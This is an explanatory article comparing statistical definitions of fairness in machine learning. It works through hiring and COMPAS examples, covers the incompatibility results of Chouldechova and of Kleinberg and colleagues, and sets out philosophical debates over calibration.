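# Competing definitions of fairness in machine learning, and the case for using a regulatory one

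## What a statistical definition of fairness measures

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on whether predictive models disadvantage some groups relative to others. These models learn patterns from past records and use them to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan or an applicant will do a job well. Banks, employers and courts then act on the predictions. Most of the concern is about protected groups, which are defined by traits such as race, sex or age, and the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. Specialists in educational testing developed formal fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer scientists later rediscovered and extended them, and there are now dozens. Several of the most reasonable ones conflict, so anyone who tests a model has to choose among them. One proposal is to use the definition regulators use instead of looking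 for the morally or statistically best one.

A statistical definition of fairness, also known as a group fairness criterion, requires some rate describing a model's decisions to be equal across groups. The definitions differ in which rate they equalize, and a small set of invented numbers illustrates the differences.

### A hiring example

An employer uses a model to choose among 200 applicants. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. Group B also has 100, of whom 30 are qualified. Suppose for now that we know exactly who is qualified.

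| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 40 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 6 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 10 | 14 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 56 |

Five rates follow from these counts. The base rate describes the applicants, and the other four describe what the model did with them.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
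|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified share of those selected | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80% | 63% |

### The criteria for decisions

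G is an applicant's group, S = 1 means the applicant is selected, and Y = 1 means the applicant is truly qualified. The vertical bar in a conditional probability means "given".

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

P(S = 1 | G = A) = P(S = 1 | G = B)

The model fails demographic parity because its selection rates are 50% and 38%. The formula does not take qualification into account. An employer could pass by choosing 50 people from group A carefully and 50 from group B at random. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would fail, because its selection rates would be 50% and 30%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity on both grounds.

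Their alternative is **equalized odds**, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(S = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The model meets equalized odds because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group, and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, **equal opportunity**, which applies only to qualified people (y = 1). Any model that meets equalized odds also meets equal opportunity.

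**Predictive parity** reverses the condition. It starts from the people the model selected and requires the same share of them to be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, G = B)

The model fails this criterion, since 80% of the applicants it selects from group A are qualified, against 63% from group B. The gap arises because the groups' base rates differ. With a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the model selects 40 qualified applicants from A but only 24 from B. With a false positive rate of 20% in both, it also selects 10 of A's 50 unqualified applicants and 14 of B's 70. The model therefore treats equally qualified people alike, but a manager who knows only that it picked a new colleague has reason to think the colleague is more likely to be qualified if they come from group A. This is an instance of a general incompatibility between the criteria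 when base rates differ.

Terminology varies between authors. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls demographic parity "statistical parity" and equalized odds "error rate balance". The University of Toronto lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, while Hardt and colleagues use it to mean equal true positive rates. Checking the formulas before comparing two papers' results can prevent confusion.

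### Scores and cutoffs

Many models do not output a yes or a no. They output a score, and the employer turns it into a decision by selecting everyone at or above some cutoff. **Calibration** is a criterion for the score itself. With R for the score, it requires a given score to correspond to the same true frequency in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

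We can't tell from the counts of decisions alone whether the hiring model meets this definition, because different scores can produce the same decisions.

| Score | Group A: applicants (qualified) | Group B: applicants (qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 (30) | 10 (10) |
| 0.5 | 20 (10) | 28 (14) |
| 0.2 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) |
| 0 | 0 | 32 (0) |

This score is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, each score equals the share of applicants with that score who are qualified. For example, half of those who score 0.5 are qualified. If the employer selects everyone who scores 0.5 or more, it makes the same decisions as above, which fail predictive parity. Chouldechova explains that this can happen because predictive parity pools everyone at or above the cutoff, and the mix of scores among them can differ between groups. Here, 30 of the 50 selected applicants in group A have the top score,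 compared with 10 of the 38 in group B. Calibration guarantees predictive parity only when the score takes just two values.

Moving the cutoff also changes which fairness definitions the model meets. If the employer selects only applicants who score 1.0, every selected person in both groups is qualified, so predictive parity holds. But the true positive rates are now 60% in group A and 33% in group B, so the model no longer meets equal opportunity, even though its scores haven't changed. Anyone who calls the model fair therefore needs to specify whether they mean the score or the decisions, and if the decisions, at which cutoff.

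### The record of who was qualified

Every criterion here except demographic parity includes Y in its formula, so applying it requires a reliable record of who was truly qualified, which employers rarely have.

An employer doesn't find out how the people it turned away would have performed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this situation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. It also arises in lending, where a lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to. In the hiring example, the employer would learn that 40 of its 50 hires from group A worked out, and 24 of its 38 from group B. It could use these figures to check predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected, but not to calculate the true positive rates, because it never learns about the 10 qualified people it rejected from A and the 6 from B. An analyst who ignored them would compute rates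 of 40 out of 40 and 24 out of 24, and report no gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that any model will show an equal opportunity gap of zero if it is checked only on the people it accepted.

One remedy is to have a second model predict the missing outcomes. The predictions add their own distortion, which depends on how many people the employer rejected in each group and how wrong the predictions about them are. If the second model marked every rejected applicant as unqualified, the base rates would appear to be 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Measuring demographic parity doesn't require the missing outcomes, since the employer knows whom it selected and from which group.

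Even a complete record may measure the wrong thing. Being "qualified" is what *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes as an unobservable theoretical construct, which researchers can measure only through data that stand in for it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives sales revenue and annual review scores as examples of what a hiring tool might predict. If Y is the review score and managers give members of group B lower scores for the same work, Y is biased, and a model can still satisfy equalized odds with respect to it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls criteria that use the outcome "either meaningless or downright misleading" in such cases.

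The error need not be large. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reanalyzed data on COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The data record rearrests, which miss offenders whom the police never catch. The researchers examined what would happen if the police missed more reoffenders among white defendants than among Black ones. For the two groups' true reoffending rates to be equal, the missed reoffenders would have to make up 12% of white defendants. At that level, the gaps in error rates grew rather than closed under most assumptions about which defendants the missed reoffenders were, and the data cannot show which assumption is right.

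Demographic parity does better here too. According to *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022), cutoffs chosen to satisfy it don't change when the records of who is qualified are biased, though errors in the applicants' other data can shift them, as they can shift the cutoffs for other criteria. Biased qualification records don't affect these cutoffs because demographic parity doesn't take qualification into account.

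### Definitions that do not compare group totals

Two further ideas of fairness start from individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced **individual fairness**, which requires that similar people get similar decisions. The formal version needs a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants x and y, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose of the job to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. The difference between their chances of selection must not exceed that distance. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 80%.

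Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance between individuals is among the most challenging parts of their scheme. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a company that has two openings and three eligible applicants. One applicant has a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant experience, another has a master's degree and the same experience, and someone has to put a number on the distance between them.

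The other idea is to ask what would have happened to the same person as a member of a different group. A **counterfactual test** changes only the group stated in the input and checks whether the output changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied it to a model that rates internet comments for toxicity. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The test requires running the model twice but needs no record of true outcomes. It is also independent of the group criteria, since a model can satisfy equalized odds and completely fail the counterfactual test, or the reverse, as Garg and colleagues point out. Equal outputs are not always right, though. A good toxicity model should rate "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the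 first is a common insult.

The simple counterfactual test, which changes only a person's recorded group, is narrower than the philosophical idea behind it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. Its example is an insurer that charges more for red cars, which members of one race prefer although they have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer never uses race, so changing it on the form doesn't change the price, and the pricing passes the simple test. The pricing fails the paper's definition because a driver of another race might have bought a car of another color. Applying that definition requires a causal model of how race affects the rest of a person's record, and that model rests on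 strong assumptions. Looser descriptions of counterfactual fairness blur the two standards. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for instance, explains it with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all other attributes stay constant, which is closer to the simple test.

### Theoretical and regulatory definitions

All of these definitions are theoretical, meaning that their supporters justify them with a moral or statistical argument, for example that equally qualified people deserve equal chances, or that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. A regulatory definition is a fairness test taken from a law, a regulation or an agency's guidance, and its authority comes from the body that issued it. A good counterexample can discredit a theoretical definition, but a regulatory one stays in force until somebody amends or repeals the rule.

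Under US disparate impact law, an employer must justify a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used with this law, compares groups' selection rates, as demographic parity does. But *Group Fairness Metrics*, a teaching text, warns that demographic parity is only very loosely inspired by the law and that satisfying the metric does not establish compliance. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions and found a wide gap between the metrics researchers study and what investigators need to prove.

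The border between philosophical and regulatory definitions isn't fixed. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator might impose the distance their theory requires, which would put law at the center of a philosophical definition. Companies already borrow from regulatory definitions. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found three that named the four-fifths rule.

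## Why the common criteria cannot all hold at once

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica and the software company Northpointe argued publicly over whether COMPAS, Northpointe's reoffending score, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica compared error rates, which differed sharply by race, while Northpointe compared how often the score's predictions came true, which was nearly the same for both races. Both findings can be true because, when groups have different base rates, a model that meets one of these standards will almost always fail the other.

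### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores that 18,610 people received in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and used court records to find out who had reoffended. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and calculated error rates for 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records.

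A flagged defendant corresponds to a selected applicant in the hiring example, and a reoffender corresponds to a qualified applicant. The main difference is that being flagged harms the defendant. A false positive is a defendant COMPAS flagged who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders COMPAS did not flag, which equals 100% minus the true positive rate.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
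|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's complaint rests on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely not to be flagged. Even when ProPublica used a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

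Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity and that COMPAS met it, as Chouldechova recounts. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, at 63% and 59%. Other critics of ProPublica proposed calibration, which COMPAS also approximately meets. ProPublica answered that the score might look unbiased to the judges who use it but looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

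*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, and so are the shares of flagged people who reoffended. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

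### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in the COMPAS data was no coincidence. The argument uses four quantities for each group: the base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). Predictive parity compares PPV, which is the share of those selected who are qualified.

Take a group of N people. It contains N × p qualified people, and the model selects a share TPR of them. It also contains N × (1 − p) unqualified people, and the model selects a share FPR of those:

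qualified and selected = N × p × TPR

unqualified and selected = N × (1 − p) × FPR

PPV is the qualified part of everyone selected, so unqualified and qualified people stand in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV among them. Dividing the second count by the first must give the same ratio:

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

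In the hiring example, group A has p = 0.5, PPV = 0.8 and TPR = 0.8, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Group B has p = 0.3, and the model selects 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people, so its false positive rate is 3/7 × 14/24 × 0.8, which is also 20%. Both rates match the counts. The identity does not depend on how the employer decides, so it applies to a neural network, a points system or a hiring manager.

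The conflict comes from the first factor, p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is qualified. These odds equal 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. Predictive parity makes the second factor equal across groups, and equal opportunity makes the third equal. If both hold, group A's false positive rate must be 7/3 times group B's, so equalized odds fails.

The same calculation shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. In ProPublica's data, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had matched its overall PPV of 61% and overall true positive rate of 63% in both groups, its false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, compared with the actual 45% and 23%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore remain even if PPV and true positive rates were equal across the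 groups. Northpointe could have equalized the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity, but only with a score that flagged a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

For yes-or-no decisions, the identity allows predictive parity and equalized odds to hold together even when base rates differ, if the model selects the same share of qualified people in each group and no unqualified people. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. For example, an employer could pick 25 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A, 15 of the 30 in group B, and nobody else. Both criteria would hold, although the employer would miss half of the qualified people. The exception therefore doesn't require "perfect prediction", as authors often suggest. Both criteria also hold if a model selects only unqualified people, and the same share of them in each group.

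### Three versions of the hiring model

The hiring model meets equalized odds but fails both predictive parity and demographic parity. Suppose the employer has a finer version of the score that ranks applicants who previously tied, and can set a separate cutoff for group B. The employer can then meet either predictive parity or demographic parity without changing any decisions for group A.

To reach predictive parity, it raises the cutoff for group B and selects 25 people, of whom 20 are qualified. To reach demographic parity, it lowers the cutoff and selects 50, of whom 27 are qualified. The last row of the table gives the impact ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' selection rates divided by the higher.

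| | Group A | B, equalized odds | B, predictive parity | B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 38 | 25 | 50 |
| Qualified among them | 40 | 24 | 20 | 27 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 67% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| PPV | 80% | 63% | 80% | 54% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To satisfy predictive parity, the employer must be stricter with group B, which gives qualified applicants from B a 67% chance of selection, compared with 80% for those from A. The impact ratio falls from 0.76, just under the four-fifths threshold, to 0.50. Demographic parity instead requires the employer to be more lenient with group B, and nearly half of the people it then hires from that group are unqualified.

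Choosing a better cutoff would not make the first repair work. With PPV at 80% in group B, the identity gives a false positive rate of 3/7 × 0.25 × TPR, or about 11% of the true positive rate. Even if the employer found all 30 qualified people in group B, the false positive rate would be only about 11%, so it could not reach group A's 20%.

### The theorem for scores

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by handing over a score and leaving the cutoff to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that scores face a conflict of their own. They consider scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

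- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified. This is slightly stricter than requiring only that a score correspond to the same frequency in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

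The balance conditions extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof starts by adding up the scores in a group. If 20 people score 0.5, their scores total 10, and calibration requires that 10 of them be qualified. The same holds at every score, so the total of all scores in the group equals the number of qualified people in it. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate p.

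Now let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. The group's average combines the two in proportion to their numbers:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy both groups' equations only if 1 − y = 0, which means y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and all three conditions can hold, though a particular score may still violate them. Giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three, but it is useless for choosing between applicants.

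The calibrated score from the hiring example illustrates the theorem by failing both balance conditions. Qualified applicants average 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B, and unqualified applicants average 0.26 and 0.17. A cutoff of 0.5 still turns the same score into decisions that meet equalized odds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because balance compares average scores, while equalized odds compares the share of qualified and unqualified applicants on each side of one cutoff. The decisions are still subject to the conflict between criteria, since they fail predictive parity.

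### Keeping calibration and equalizing one kind of error

A developer who insists on calibration could settle for equalizing only one kind of error across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, find that this is often possible but has unattractive consequences. They measure false negatives by how far qualified people's average score falls below 1, and false positives by the average score of unqualified people. When a score is calibrated, the two errors are proportional within each group, and the group's base rate sets the ratio. If base rates differ, equalizing one kind of error therefore leaves the other unequal, unless both are zero.

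Suppose the developer already has the best calibrated score available for each group. It can't improve the scores of the group with the larger error, so it can equalize the errors only by making the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information about randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group and giving them the group's base rate as their score.

In the hiring example, qualified applicants average a score of 0.74 in group A and 0.61 in group B. To close that gap, the employer would have to replace the scores of about 56% of group A's applicants, chosen at random, with 0.5. Even an applicant with a score of 1.0, who is certain to be qualified, could be given 0.5. Qualified applicants in group A would then average 0.61, the same as in group B. But unqualified applicants in group A would average 0.39, up from 0.26, while those in group B stayed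 at 0.17, so the gap between the unqualified applicants would more than double.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method does better from the same starting scores. They suggest that in practice, choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be wiser than seeking a relaxed version of both.

### Demographic parity against equalized odds

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. A group's selection rate combines the rates at which the model selects its qualified and unqualified members:

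selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

In the hiring example, the gap in selection rates is 20 points × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12 points, the difference between 50% and 38%. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of selection, so the employer does no better than choosing at random.

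Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same two exceptions and illustrate them with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of its 2,000 young workers would. The bank could run its model in three ways:

| | Selection rate, experienced / young | True positive rate, experienced / young | False positive rate, experienced / young |
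|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria met | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds only | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Demographic parity only | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

The version that meets both criteria is no better than a lottery, and it turns away 70% of the people who would have repaid. Some accounts overlook this case. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, remark in passing that equal average scores are inconsistent with their two balance conditions whenever base rates differ. That is true of any informative score, but a score that averages the same for qualified and unqualified people meets all three conditions.

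In the hiring example, even an employer who knew exactly who was qualified would have to make at least 20 mistakes to meet demographic parity.

### Which combinations remain possible

Some pairs of criteria are compatible despite these results. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) examines every combination of seven common definitions: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, equal accuracy, an equal share of qualified people among those the model rejects, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives.

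They call a combination possible if it leaves some freedom in every cell of the table of outcomes, over a range of unequal base rates. This excludes loopholes such as a model that makes no false positives. By this standard, all 21 pairs are possible. The next table shows one way to meet each pair of the four main definitions, using the applicants from the hiring example.

| Equal across groups | A: selected (qualified) | B: selected (qualified) | Rates that differ, A / B |
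|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 50 (40) | 38 (24) | Selection 50% / 38%, PPV 80% / 63% |
| TPR and PPV | 50 (40) | 30 (24) | Selection 50% / 30%, FPR 20% / 9% |
| FPR and PPV | 25 (20) | 35 (28) | Selection 25% / 35%, TPR 40% / 93% |
| Selection rate and TPR | 50 (40) | 50 (24) | FPR 20% / 37%, PPV 80% / 48% |
| Selection rate and FPR | 40 (30) | 40 (26) | TPR 60% / 87%, PPV 75% / 65% |
| Selection rate and PPV | 25 (20) | 25 (20) | TPR 40% / 67%, FPR 10% / 7% |

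Some of these are hard to defend. In the third row, a qualified applicant from group A has less than half the chance that a qualified applicant from group B has. An employer who can meet two definitions still has to make a moral decision about who bears the remaining differences.

According to Defrance and De Bie, only five of the 35 sets of three definitions are possible, and no set of four is. Some of the five are less useful than they sound. One combines demographic parity with equal true and false positive rates, which they acknowledge amounts to the lottery again. Another takes the second row of the table and adds an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, which that row already guarantees. A more useful set combines equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. The original hiring model satisfies all three, since its predictions are right for 80%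 of the applicants in each group. But none of the five combines both halves of equalized odds with predictive parity, which is the combination at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

### How much room small tolerances leave

So far, "equal" has meant exactly equal, but few employers or courts would object to a difference of one or two points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that allowing small differences doesn't remove the conflict. A score can nearly meet their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the score is nearly perfect. The theorem doesn't include a numerical threshold for "nearly", so it doesn't settle whether a tolerance of, for example, five points is enough in practice.

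Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the criteria can often hold together if small differences between groups are allowed. They used a computer search to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have at each pair of base rates. When all three measures had to match exactly across groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all at equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to ten points, they found 199,314. With a limit of five points, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they say differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

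The hiring example, with a 20-point difference, is at the edge of that range. Suppose group A's rates stay the same and the employer uses the full five points of slack in group B's favor, giving group B a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. Group B's PPV would then be 71%, still nine points below group A's. The employer can get all three rates within five points only by making fewer mistakes. For instance, it could select 46 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 30 from group B, 25 of them qualified. This would require a model that produces 11 false positives instead of 24, and the impact ratio would be 0.65.

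Chouldechova's identity explains another of Bell and colleagues' findings, that there is more room when base rates are close to 50%. The identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, and the same ten-point gap in base rates produces a larger ratio when the rates are further from 50%. Base rates of 50% and 40% give odds that differ by a factor of 1.5, while 20% and 10% give a factor of 2.25.

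Bell and colleagues also tested real data: Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and US census records. These gave 32 pairs of an outcome and a trait, such as income and race. For each pair, they used an optimization program to look for a selection of a given number of people in which each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV were 0.8 to 1.2 times those of a reference group, without lowering overall PPV. The program found such a selection for every number tried in 15 pairs, for only some numbers in 14, and for none in three.

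The program succeeded less often when base rates differed widely. Of the eight pairs with gaps of more than ten points, only one worked for every number of people selected, and two never worked. One of those two was the German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. The program did better with a slightly larger gap in the census data, between racial groups' rates of long travel times to work, because those base rates were closer to 50%. It succeeded on that pair when it selected between 5% and 55% of people.

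These results are weaker evidence than the headline count suggests, mainly because the program knew the true outcomes when it made its selections. It showed that an acceptable list of people existed, which is much easier than training a model to find those people from their application forms. Bell and colleagues do not show how to train such a model.

The tolerance is also loose when places are scarce. Suppose an employer selects 5% of the qualified people in one group and 15% in the other. The false negative rates are 95% and 85%, well within the permitted range, yet a qualified person in the second group is three times as likely to be selected. This may help explain why the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the condition, passed only when the program selected between 5% and 10% of patients.

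When equalized odds holds, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Groups whose base rates differ by less than five points will therefore also meet demographic parity to within five points. In the hiring example, base rates differ by 20 points, so to stay within that tolerance TPR could exceed FPR by at most 25 points, compared with 60 now. That would bring the model much closer to selecting at random. A ratio test such as the four-fifths rule gives more leeway, but a model can pass it by making more mistakes. If the hiring model's false positive rate rose from 20% to 27% in both groups, equalized odds would still hold and the impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to just over 0.80.

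Better prediction therefore makes equalized odds easier to reconcile with predictive parity, because fewer false positives bring PPV close to 100% in every group, but harder to reconcile with demographic parity, because selection rates move toward the base rates. Bargh and colleagues recommend that organizations check whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity, which some legal frameworks use.

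## Moral arguments for choosing one criterion

Fair prediction may be possible even though the criteria conflict. If fairness requires only one of them, a model can fail the others and still be fair. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to work out which one it requires, and calibration, equal error rates and demographic parity all have defenders.

### The case for calibration

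In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration is the only common criterion that fairness might require. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it fails, since fairness cannot require a criterion that a perfectly fair predictor fails.

In Hedden's case, each person receives a random coin, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

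Room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so each room has 10 "heads people".

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
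| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor fails demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both of Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. Hedden counts ten failed criteria in all. Calibration holds, because each score is the true probability for that person's coin.

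The incompatibility proofs do not explain these failures, since the base rates are equal. The predictor makes fewer mistakes in room A because the coins there are further from 50-50. The predictions for room B cannot be improved, so the only way to equalize the true and false positive rates is to make the predictions for room A worse, which would help nobody in room B. One way to do this would be to ignore the labels of two thirds of the people in room A, picked at random, and guess heads for 45% of them.

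Hedden admits that people differ from coins but argues that the difference doesn't matter. If real borrowers are sent to the two rooms at random, an algorithm whose scores match their true probabilities of default can again fail every criterion except calibration, depending on who ends up where. It still doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. The same argument applies to any other behavior an algorithm might predict.

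Besides eliminating calibration's rivals, Hedden gives a positive reason for calibration. A miscalibrated score stands for different probabilities in different groups, so using it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women.

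Calibration can require a model to use the protected trait. Hedden gives an extreme example in which coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and coins in room B have a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated score then depends on the room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration.

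### Replies to Hedden

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release a defendant repeatedly to see how often they reoffend. COMPAS and most other models instead estimate a person's risk from the records of similar people.

Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They compare two ways of pricing car insurance, one based on a customer's own driving record and the other on the accidents of people of similar age and gender. The second makes customers pay for how others drive, which conflicts with the principle, accepted by many philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals. The benefits of prediction can outweigh this principle, but perhaps only if the harm of mistakes is spread proportionately across groups, and equalized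 odds could be part of that condition.

This reply leaves open whether fairness requires equalized odds, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion the condition would involve. The principle is also contested. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom they discuss, points out that even judgments based on individual evidence rely on generalizations. Hedden's second version of the case raises a further difficulty, because the algorithm that scores the borrowers could have learned from other people's records. That version still differs from real cases, because nobody has ever suffered discrimination for being in room A, and being there doesn't affect anyone's income or schooling. Hedden acknowledges this difference but maintains that one fair predictor that fails a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion.

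In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the positive argument for calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu points out that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of the outcome for Black and white people alike, and for 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike, but to 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has an 80% chance if we classify her by race, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use race, sex and age together. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibrating by race does not solve it, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

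Hu's argument removes calibration's special status without favoring another criterion, because Hu finds the same gap between group statistics and individuals in the arguments for other criteria. The argument also leaves calibration a more modest use, since a judge who knows that scores run too high for women and ignores this will make avoidable mistakes, even if correcting the scores doesn't settle what any particular woman's score means.

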